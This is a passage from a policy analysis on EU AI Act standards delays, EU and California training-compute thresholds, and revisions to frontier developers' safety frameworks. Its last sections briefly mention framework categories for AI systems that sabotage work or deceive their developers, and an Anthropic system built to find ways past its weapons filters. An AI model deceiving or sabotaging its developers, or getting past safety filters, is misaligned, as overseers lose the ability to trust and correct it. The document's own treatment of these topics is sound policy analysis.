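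The company can't do any of this yet, because no standard for Article 15 has reached the Official Journal. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists a draft on cybersecurity, which was out for public consultation until July 30, but none devoted to accuracy or robustness. A system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital components. But the first standard for that law came out only on November 18, 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

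Article 17, on quality management, is the only requirement that has gone the whole way:

1. The Act requires providers to have written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their systems, managing data and reporting serious incidents.
2. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for a standard on this, along with others.
3. Around November 2025 the two bodies opened the draft, EN 18286, to public enquiry.
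4. National members approved it in a formal vote that closed on June 11, 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).
5. In July CEN and CENELEC published it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act.
6. The Commission cited it, and the presumption took effect on October 14, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records.

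EN 18286 took 41 months from the request, and it covers how a company organises its work, not how well its product performs. It can help the recruitment company set up a procedure for measuring wrong rejections, but the company still won't know how many are acceptable.

The other standards are further behind. The table gives their status in July, the latest detailed list from Danish Standards.

| Subject | Draft | Status in July 2026 |
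|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In consultation until July 30 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In consultation until July 30 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In consultation until August 20 |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation over, comments being processed before a vote |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Consultation expected in September |

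On October 21, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep updated, still listed every standard except the quality management standard as under development. No other AI Act standard appears to have been cited by early December.

### Two missed deadlines

The Commission sent its first request 14 months before the AI Act was published, so the committee began writing standards for a law that politicians were still negotiating. The standards were due in April 2025. That February, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found basic problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

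The Commission issued a revised request in June 2025. According to European Parliament Research, the new deadline was August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too, and by then they expected to adopt the standards in 2026.

Smith blames the tight timetable, the scarce resources of the standards bodies, and the size and diversity of the committee, JTC 21. Around 200 people registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the trade union publication *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (ETUC, 2025). He also points out that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. Working faster would probably help least with this last problem. Standards committees write down methods that specialists already accept, such as how to test a lift cable, so they can't standardise a test that specialists are still inventing.

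EU standards are often late, even for simple products. The revision of the European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade, and Smith suggests that AI may be harder to standardize than cement. Nearly all manufacturers covered by some cybersecurity rules for radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessments until the Commission cited the standards in 2025.

### The shortcut of October 2025

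In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing the drafts would then receive them for information and final comments. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote. Any comments from the enquiry would go into the next edition, which the committee would start preparing immediately.

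Normally the committee answers objections before it publishes. Under the shortcut, a national member could point out during the enquiry that a test for bias was easy to cheat, and the committee could publish the test anyway. The Commission's own review would then be the last chance to catch the mistake. If the Commission cited the standard, companies could rely on that test until a new edition replaced it. But starting the next edition at once is much better than waiting five years for a review, and for a technology like AI it might be sensible even without a deadline.

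Critics also worried about who writes the standards. Before the boards met, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for. The European Commission replied by citing a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. It also said it held no information on experts' employers.

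The number of participants is a poor measure of influence, because some have far more time than others. An expert on international AI standards, interviewed for Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), contrasted well-paid people who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. A drafting group chosen from the most active members will tend to favour those who can work 80 hours. But other interviewees described how wide participation can delay agreement, saying that people who could attend only occasionally reopened questions on which the rest had nearly agreed.

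CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups, and that the public enquiry remained open to everyone. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

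So far there is little sign that the boards' decision has saved time. The quality management standard went through a formal vote after all, and in July the computer vision draft was heading for another vote. The drafts on bias and data quality hadn't reached public consultation nine months after the decision.

### The fallback that the Commission didn't use

The AI Act includes a fallback for late standards. Under Article 41, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. These give companies the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, and the Commission withdraws them once it has cited a standard that covers the same requirements. It has used a similar power for medical devices, for instance in 2022, when it set common specifications for tests that detect infections such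 as HIV.

The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted any common specifications for the AI Act. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to, because it valued the technical knowledge and the agreement among industry and society that a standards committee provides. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

This argument has some merit, because Commission officials would have faced the same lack of accepted tests as the committee, with far fewer people to work on it. They would also have had to persuade companies to invest in specifications that a standard might soon replace. But the power exists for exactly this situation, and the Commission could have tried it on something simpler than robustness, such as what events a system must log. In the preamble to the 2026 law, the legislators list the late arrival of common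 specifications among the reasons for the postponement, although the Commission, the only body that could have written them, had decided not to.

### Why an existing international standard wouldn't do

ISO and IEC published an AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, check its own work and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can certify compliance. Roberts and Ziosi found that some companies, including Anthropic, had begun to use it, though their interviewees described low take-up of international AI standards in general.

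The standard goes out of date slowly because it contains little about what an AI system can do. A company certified in 2024 for a chatbot that answered customers' questions could keep its certificate in 2027 for an agent that issues refunds, provided it redid its risk assessment and followed its own procedures. An auditor can check that the company did the assessment, but the standard sets no threshold for judging whether the agent is safe enough.

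The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, the requirement it most resembles, and ruled it unsuitable. One reason was that the standard and the Act define "risk" differently. ISO management standards generally define it as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. If the recruitment software rejects older applicants and nobody notices, it harms those applicants but may not affect the company's objectives. However, ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI affects people, so the gap is narrower than the two definitions suggest.

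Management standards are an even worse fit for the criteria the Commission applies to other harmonised standards. The Commission expects requirements to concern a product's design and properties, not the competence of the company that makes it, and it expects tests that others can reproduce. International committees had found it easier to agree on procedures than on product tests, so Europe had to write most of the missing product requirements and tests itself. Its own committee also finished the management standard first.

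### Can anyone standardise the frontier?

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards, and used fairness in large language models as a test case. Specialists have well-studied ways to measure and reduce bias in older software that sorts people into groups, such as "interview" and "reject". It is much less clear what to measure in a language model, because it produces text for thousands of purposes and its developer updates it often. Values also differ between countries. One interviewee said that software built to the American "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most favoured group's, would be illegal to use in Britain.

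The researchers conclude that bodies such as ISO should stick to "trailing-edge" problems, where good practice is well established, and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster organisations. A formal standard would require a developer to evaluate a model and would describe how to organise the evaluation. A separate technical specification, from an industry group or a government AI safety institute, would contain the tests. The US federal encryption standard already works similarly, with a separate list of approved algorithms.

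Fairness is a difficult case because people disagree about both what it is and how to test it, and Roberts and Ziosi don't present it as representative. People might agree more easily on how to test whether a model can break into a computer network. But Roberts and Ziosi's argument that ISO is too slow doesn't depend on the fairness example. They also note that ISO's faster procedures allow less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to write rules that suit themselves.

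*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) had already proposed that the institutes take a larger part. They employ technical experts, work for governments and already cooperate across borders. The proposal compared three groups that could set standards together:

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
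| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, UK and EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of the ISO/IEC AI committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

These ratings are judgements, but they show an awkward trade-off between speed and legitimacy. The proposal gives safety thresholds to the group it does because that group could act fastest, but the group also has the least legitimacy, and the thresholds would probably be the most contested standards of all.

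Little seems to have come of the idea. A year later, Roberts and Ziosi found that two industry-backed groups, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, had formal links to the ISO/IEC committee, while the safety institutes' relationships with standards bodies appeared weak. The institutes do not appear to have jointly written an international standard since.

As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, including the most advanced ones. Their developers can follow a code of practice instead.

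### A floating date becomes a fixed one

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a set of amendments to the AI Act. According to Niestadt (2026) in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the proposal would have made the rules' start dates depend on when standards or other support became available. Once the Commission confirmed that they were available, companies would have had six months to comply for the listed uses and twelve for regulated products. If the confirmation never came, the rules would have applied anyway on December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

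SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the rules' start date tied to the standards. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay, and several civil society groups had asked the Commission not to reopen the Act. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical, and doesn't appear to have estimated how much harm the rules could have prevented during the delay.

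The member states' governments and the Parliament both chose fixed dates, the latest the Commission had proposed. Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Companies can now budget for a known date, but the rules can no longer take effect sooner if the standards committee works faster.

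The new dates also determine which products are exempt. If a company first sells a system before the high-risk requirements take effect for it, the company can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Recruitment software launched in November 2027 would be exempt, although under the original timetable it would have had to comply from launch. Frequent redesigns will eventually bring many systems under the rules, but the exemption gives companies an incentive to leave old systems unchanged.

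### Was it right to wait?

The case for waiting is that a company can't sensibly build towards "appropriate" accuracy when nobody has said how to measure it. Without standards, large firms would have hired lawyers and consultants to guess, and small ones might have left the market. Authorities in different countries could have reached different answers, and some countries had no working authority.

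The EU didn't wait for standards when its medical device regulation began to apply in 2021. That worked tolerably well because manufacturers and auditors could keep using familiar standards such as IEC 62304. Providers of recruitment or credit-scoring software had far fewer established standards to use. The comparison supports delaying requirements that depend on new tests, but gives less support for delaying duties such as keeping logs, which companies could have started to meet with ordinary engineering practice and brief guidance.

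The less charitable reading is that the slowest committee determined when the rules would apply to everyone. The original law fixed the dates and made the standards optional, but legislators changed it when the standards didn't arrive. Companies that would rather not be regulated now know that late standards can postpone the rules, and some of them employ committee members. None of the published evidence shows that anyone stalled on purpose, and the difficulty of the work is enough to explain the delay. Even so, it is unwise to let people who help write a standard benefit from its delay.

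Both readings fit the facts, and the second is mainly a criticism of the Act's design. Its high-risk requirements were due to start together, so the unfinished standards also delayed the requirement whose standard was nearly ready. Companies could buy the quality management standard by the original date in August 2026, and ten weeks later it carried a legal presumption of conformity. But the duty it supports will apply only from December 2027. The legislators could have given each requirement its own start date, with common specifications as the fallback. That would have been messier for companies, especially since the quality system has to include risk management, whose standard is unfinished. But a disagreement about how to test for bias would then have delayed only the rules on bias.

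The new timetable is tight. The quality management standard took about eleven months from the start of its public enquiry until it gave companies a presumption of conformity. If the drafts on data quality and bias entered consultation in September 2026 as planned and take equally long, companies will be able to rely on them from about August 2027. That would leave less than four months before the rules apply, although the Commission had proposed giving companies six. Skipping the formal vote could save some time, but a critical review by the Commission could cancel out that saving. In the preamble, the legislators ask the Commission to have the necessary support ready "in due time", but they don't say what happens if it isn't.

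## Who may change an AI law's thresholds as models improve?

The AI Act's duties for the most advanced general-purpose models began in August 2025 without any harmonised standards. They depend instead on the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (1 followed by 25 zeros) poses "systemic risks". Its developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's law uses a threshold of 10^26. Both figures date from 2023, but the power to change them differs greatly between the EU and California.

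### Why laws count operations

A regulator can't test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists, but a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives further reasons for using training compute. Bigger runs have tended to produce more capable models, outsiders can check hardware use without seeing a model's design, and the high cost of computing keeps small companies below the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as "pragmatic compromises" between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure.

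The estimate itself is simple. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is above the EU's line and well below California's. A regulator could check the figure against the hardware. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and works at 40% of that speed, 16,000 chips would need about 65 days. Erben and colleagues cite research in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two.

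Regulators mostly have to trust the figures companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it compared had an independent technical way to verify those figures.

### Should the number go down or up?

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. If the amount needed fell threefold a year, a developer could use about 1.1 × 10^24 operations to match a model trained two years earlier at exactly the EU's threshold. The presumption would not apply to the new model, even though it would be just as capable.

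Published estimates of the real rate vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several. One estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the computing needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. A newer estimate of 3.2-fold a year is based on the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on hard science questions, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses more recent models, includes improvements made late in training, and estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the data. MIRI is a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, and a faster rate makes its case for a halt more urgent.

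| Yearly fall in computing needed | Operations needed after two years to match a 10^25 model |
|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.2-fold | 9.6 × 10^23 |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The 3.2-fold estimate has a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Even at the low end of that range, the new model would need less than half the EU's limit.

The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer close to the best. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, writes that no model on the market had used more than 10^26 operations in training when the Biden administration first adopted that figure in 2023. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025, and the research group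 Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Lawmakers worried about a particular danger, such as a model that can help someone shut down a power grid, need to lower the threshold as smaller models gain that ability. Those worried about new abilities that nobody has studied yet need to raise it as the largest models grow.

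The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the definition becomes harder to meet as those models improve. A 2026 model that only equals a 2024 one could reasonably fall outside it. That model may still be as dangerous as the older one was, unless potential victims have improved their defences since.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because regulators can evaluate only a limited number. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Erben and colleagues also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year, which is sensible because at fivefold annual growth, a tenfold increase offsets only about 17 months of growth.

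Repeatedly lowering a compute threshold would eventually stop working. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, leaving regulators no large computing centre to watch.

Changing a training-compute threshold also can't account for inference, the computing a model does when it answers. A developer can get better results by letting a model work on a problem for an hour instead of a minute, which adds nothing to its training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found none that attached a duty to inference.

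### The Commission's two powers

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the online copy of that part of the AI Act, the Commission "shall" change the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by a delegated act, which works as follows:

1. The Commission consults experts chosen by the member states.
2. It adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit.
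3. Either of them can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. They can't rewrite it.
4. If neither objects, the change takes effect. This can happen sooner if both say in advance that they won't object.

*Article 97* of the EU AI Act also lets Parliament or the Council revoke the Commission's entire delegated power at any time. Otherwise, the power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either of them objects.

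Once the Commission has decided, an update therefore takes three to six months. At recent rates, the largest training runs would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in that time. That delay is tolerable, and much shorter than the 41 months the AI Act's first harmonised standard took.

The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold. Suppose a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation. The small model takes only 2 × 10^24 operations to train but can carry out long tasks by itself. The Commission could designate it on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists, considering factors such as the model's autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The company could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

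A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer has to give substantiated arguments based on the model's specific characteristics, and the Commission can reject them. Officials can also designate models below the threshold, so they can correct mistakes in both directions without changing the number. But they have to assess each model separately, and a unit of 36 people could quickly fall behind if hundreds of models crossed the threshold.

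The Commission doesn't appear to have used either power. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of July 27, 2026, and no delegated act seems to have changed it since. The Commission has not publicly designated a model and, judging from its website, has not published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires.

There have been warnings that the EU AI Act's threshold may need updating. According to a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons in 2025, many models were probably above it, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached frontier abilities with less computing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office presented a review of recent technical developments to the Act's advisory forum in November 2026.

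The Commission may have a good reason to wait. It could not start enforcing these duties until August 2026, and raising the threshold then would have released some developers before anyone had properly checked them. But "when necessary" leaves the timing to the Commission and sets no date by which it must justify keeping the old threshold. McCray and colleagues' survey of American regulators suggests that such reviews often don't happen.

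### California's yearly recommendation

California's SB 53 gives nobody outside the Legislature the power to change its thresholds. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and recommend any changes. Those definitions include the training threshold of 10^26 operations and the annual revenue of $500 million above which stricter duties apply.

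California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the state's Department of Technology has to consider. A developer should be able to tell as early as possible whether the law covers it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. The department must also follow any definition in federal law that fits the purposes of the state law.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A California State Assembly analysis records that lawmakers removed that power and added the annual report. The department stopped accepting public input for the first report on June 1, 2026. The state's register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August, and no recommendation appears to have come out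 by early December.

If the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and the Legislature passes an ordinary bill that year, the change will normally apply from January 1, 2028. The largest training runs could grow another fivefold in the meantime. Lawmakers can make an urgent bill take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. They can also ignore the recommendation. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* predicts that the law will need repeated updates and questions whether the department can persuade lawmakers.

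California's threshold is harder to change because other states use the same definition. New York's law originally covered distilled models and included a separate test based on computing cost, but the state dropped both provisions in March 2026 to match California's wording. Illinois also uses the definition, as does the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives. Companies benefit from having one definition to follow. If California changed its threshold alone, they would have several again, so the states will probably have to act together or wait for Congress.

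### Why legislatures keep some decisions

The EU's treaties allow the legislature to delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law, and require it to define the purpose, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. The EU's Court of Justice treats political choices as essential. The Council had adopted rules on patrolling sea borders without the full legislative process, and in 2012 the Court annulled them because they gave border guards powers such as stopping and searching ships.

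It is probably safe to let the European Commission adjust the 10^25 figure. *Recital 111*, part of the EU AI Act's preamble, calls it an "initial threshold" and provides for adjustments to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Article 97 lists every provision that the Commission may amend or supplement, and Article 55, which requires developers to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, isn't on the list. The Commission can therefore change which models those duties cover, but not the duties themselves.

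In the United States, Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court last struck down laws for breaking this rule in 1935. One of them let the president make binding "codes of fair competition" that trade associations wrote. The Court has since accepted some very broad instructions, and in 2025 it upheld a telecommunications subsidy whose size an agency sets.

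Agencies still have less room than that record suggests. The Supreme Court now expects clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and since 2024 judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If Congress told an agency only to keep the definition of a frontier model "current", companies would have many grounds to challenge the agency's decisions in court. A law that let the agency choose a figure between, say, 10^25 and 10^28, after considering evidence listed in the law, would be much safer.

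Federal rules that adopt a private standard normally fix one edition, as the FDA's quality regulation does with ISO 13485. A later edition doesn't become binding until the agency amends the rule, usually after inviting public comment. CISA's catalog avoids this limit because CISA writes the list itself and the directive behind it binds only federal agencies.

These limits slow revisions, but they protect the law itself as well as companies' freedom from regulation. An official who raised the threshold to 10^30 would disable the law without a legislative vote to repeal it. A threshold that one person controls can also be easily removed. President Biden set the 2023 American threshold by executive order, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

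The limits also don't fully explain why California's lawmakers chose to keep power over the threshold. The state lets its agencies write binding regulations on many subjects, so lawmakers could probably have given the Attorney General a carefully defined power to change it.

| Change | Who decides | Time after a decision or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Usually 3 to 6 months |
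| EU designation of one model | Commission | No veto period |
| California's definitions | Legislature | About a year after a January recommendation, by an ordinary bill |
| Edition of a private standard in a US federal rule | Agency | A new rulemaking; the FDA's switch to ISO 13485 took four years from proposal to effect |

### Definitions that update themselves

Lawmakers could avoid most decisions about changing thresholds by defining frontier models relative to the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues discuss a threshold of a tenth of that run's compute. If the run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and it would rise automatically as the largest runs grew.

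But a company planning a run of 8 × 10^25 operations couldn't be sure it would stay covered. It would be covered when it started, but if a competitor then announced a run of 10^27, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the company would be exempt, although its own model hadn't changed. A leading developer could even announce an enormous run partly to free its smaller models from the rules. And because this kind of threshold is still based only on computation, it would miss models that reached the same ability with less of it.

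A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the threshold every six months and holding each training run to the threshold in force when it began. Erben and colleagues similarly suggest publishing projected ranges, since training runs typically take two to six months. These steps would make the rule easier to plan for, but they wouldn't address older dangers. If every leading model could help attackers break into power grids, a relative threshold would still exempt all but the largest.

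Maldonado prefers a definition based on dangerous capabilities. She wants Congress to have NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write one with companies' help and update it regularly. Such a definition would match the law's purpose much better, because it would cover a small distilled model that could help someone cause mass casualties but not a huge, harmless one.

The drawback is that a developer can't measure an ability before training the model that has it. Also, if the law covered whoever failed a test, every developer would have to take the test to find out whether the law applied. For a small company, that could cost more than the rest of the compliance work. Even after testing, people may discover new abilities when they start using the model, as the EU's legislators acknowledge in the Act's preamble.

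A better law would use a compute threshold to decide who must notify the regulator and run tests, and the test results to decide who has heavier duties. *Beyond Training* also treats compute thresholds as useful for spotting potentially capable models early, but not for governing them after training. The law would still need to include a power to designate efficient models that fall below the threshold.

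The AI Act already allows much of this. It classifies a model as posing systemic risk if suitable tests show high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute, and the Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act. The Commission doesn't appear to have added any. A published benchmark would go out of date as the invented standard's 500 requests did, and Parliament and the Council would have three months to object to each replacement made by delegated act.

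## Do developers' own safety frameworks and codes of practice keep up?

An AI developer can replace an outdated threshold in its own safety rules without a delegated act. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since, slightly more often than MITRE has updated ATT&CK over the same period. But the company that must follow these rules also decides when to change them, and some of its revisions removed promises that would have been expensive to keep.

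### From a capability to a decision

METR counted twelve companies with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the frameworks work in four steps:

1. A capability threshold describes an ability that calls for extra protection. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
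2. An evaluation checks whether a model has that ability.
3. If it does, the company needs certain safeguards. For this threshold, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous answers, checks on who gets exceptions, and protection against theft of the model's weights.
4. Senior managers decide whether to go ahead. At Anthropic these are the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer".

OpenAI has two thresholds for each danger. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

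Several thresholds compare a model with a fixed baseline. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares help with new weapons to a world that has only the best AI of 2023. A fixed baseline stops a threshold from rising just because people have become used to powerful models. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold can rise as those models improve.

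### What three companies changed

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason for most revisions. The table sorts the main changes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Version | Answered new abilities or evidence | Loosened a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Full assessment after six months of improvements to a model, up from three |
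| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | – | No required protection against sophisticated insiders at the current security level |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | New category for sabotage by AI systems | No commitment to pause |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Revised thresholds for automated research and new weapons | Unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees, previously for all staff with ordinary clearance |
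| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | New category for AI that improves itself | Persuasion dropped; requirements may change if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | Plans for AI that deceives its developers | Adoption may depend on what other companies do |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Threshold for harmful manipulation | – |

Some of the loosening was sensible. Anthropic found that assessing models every three months pushed its teams to run tests often when they should have been improving the tests. A longer interval could produce better evidence if models don't change too much between assessments.

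The insider change is harder to judge. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that gets past the filters than through theft by an employee. But eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level of security, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had changed its mind about insiders or run out of time to guard against them.

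OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for model behavior. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its safety framework, so the two companies evidently disagreed about whether such frameworks should cover that danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that OpenAI had also stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this out of its list of changes.

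### The pause that Anthropic stopped promising

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment. Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

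A second reason is that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that admitting this could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 the company widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

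In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thinks that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, though he would rather it admit this openly than quietly break them later. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the policy at first but became more positive. They still worry that breaking a public promise to pause would have hurt Anthropic's reputation in a way that a report admitting high risk does not. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without what Anthropic added to compensate.

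Those additions are a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal was to build a system that finds ways past Anthropic's weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's paid bug-hunting programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this in October, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough to fail, unlike a promise to review a document "regularly". But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, which Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework". The goals are also not binding.

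In late November, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This counts against the suspicion that the company would never accept the cost of pausing. But no published rule sets conditions for resuming releases, so the pause lasts as long as Anthropic wants. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to have a framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027.

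### When every model passes the test

A threshold stays current only if the evaluation used to detect it does too. Suppose a company tests hacking ability with 50 puzzles and treats a score below 25 as evidence that a model can't break into a real company's network. Three successive models score 10, 49 and 50. The first result is reassuring, because a model that fails easy puzzles will probably fail at something harder. The other two results don't show whether either model could break into a real network, and the third model could be slightly or vastly better than the second.

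AI systems have outgrown public tests of hacking. The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months". David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, a company that attacks clients' systems to find weaknesses, said that its AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered those tests useless. Slater sells an alternative to them, but his account is consistent with the Stanford warning.

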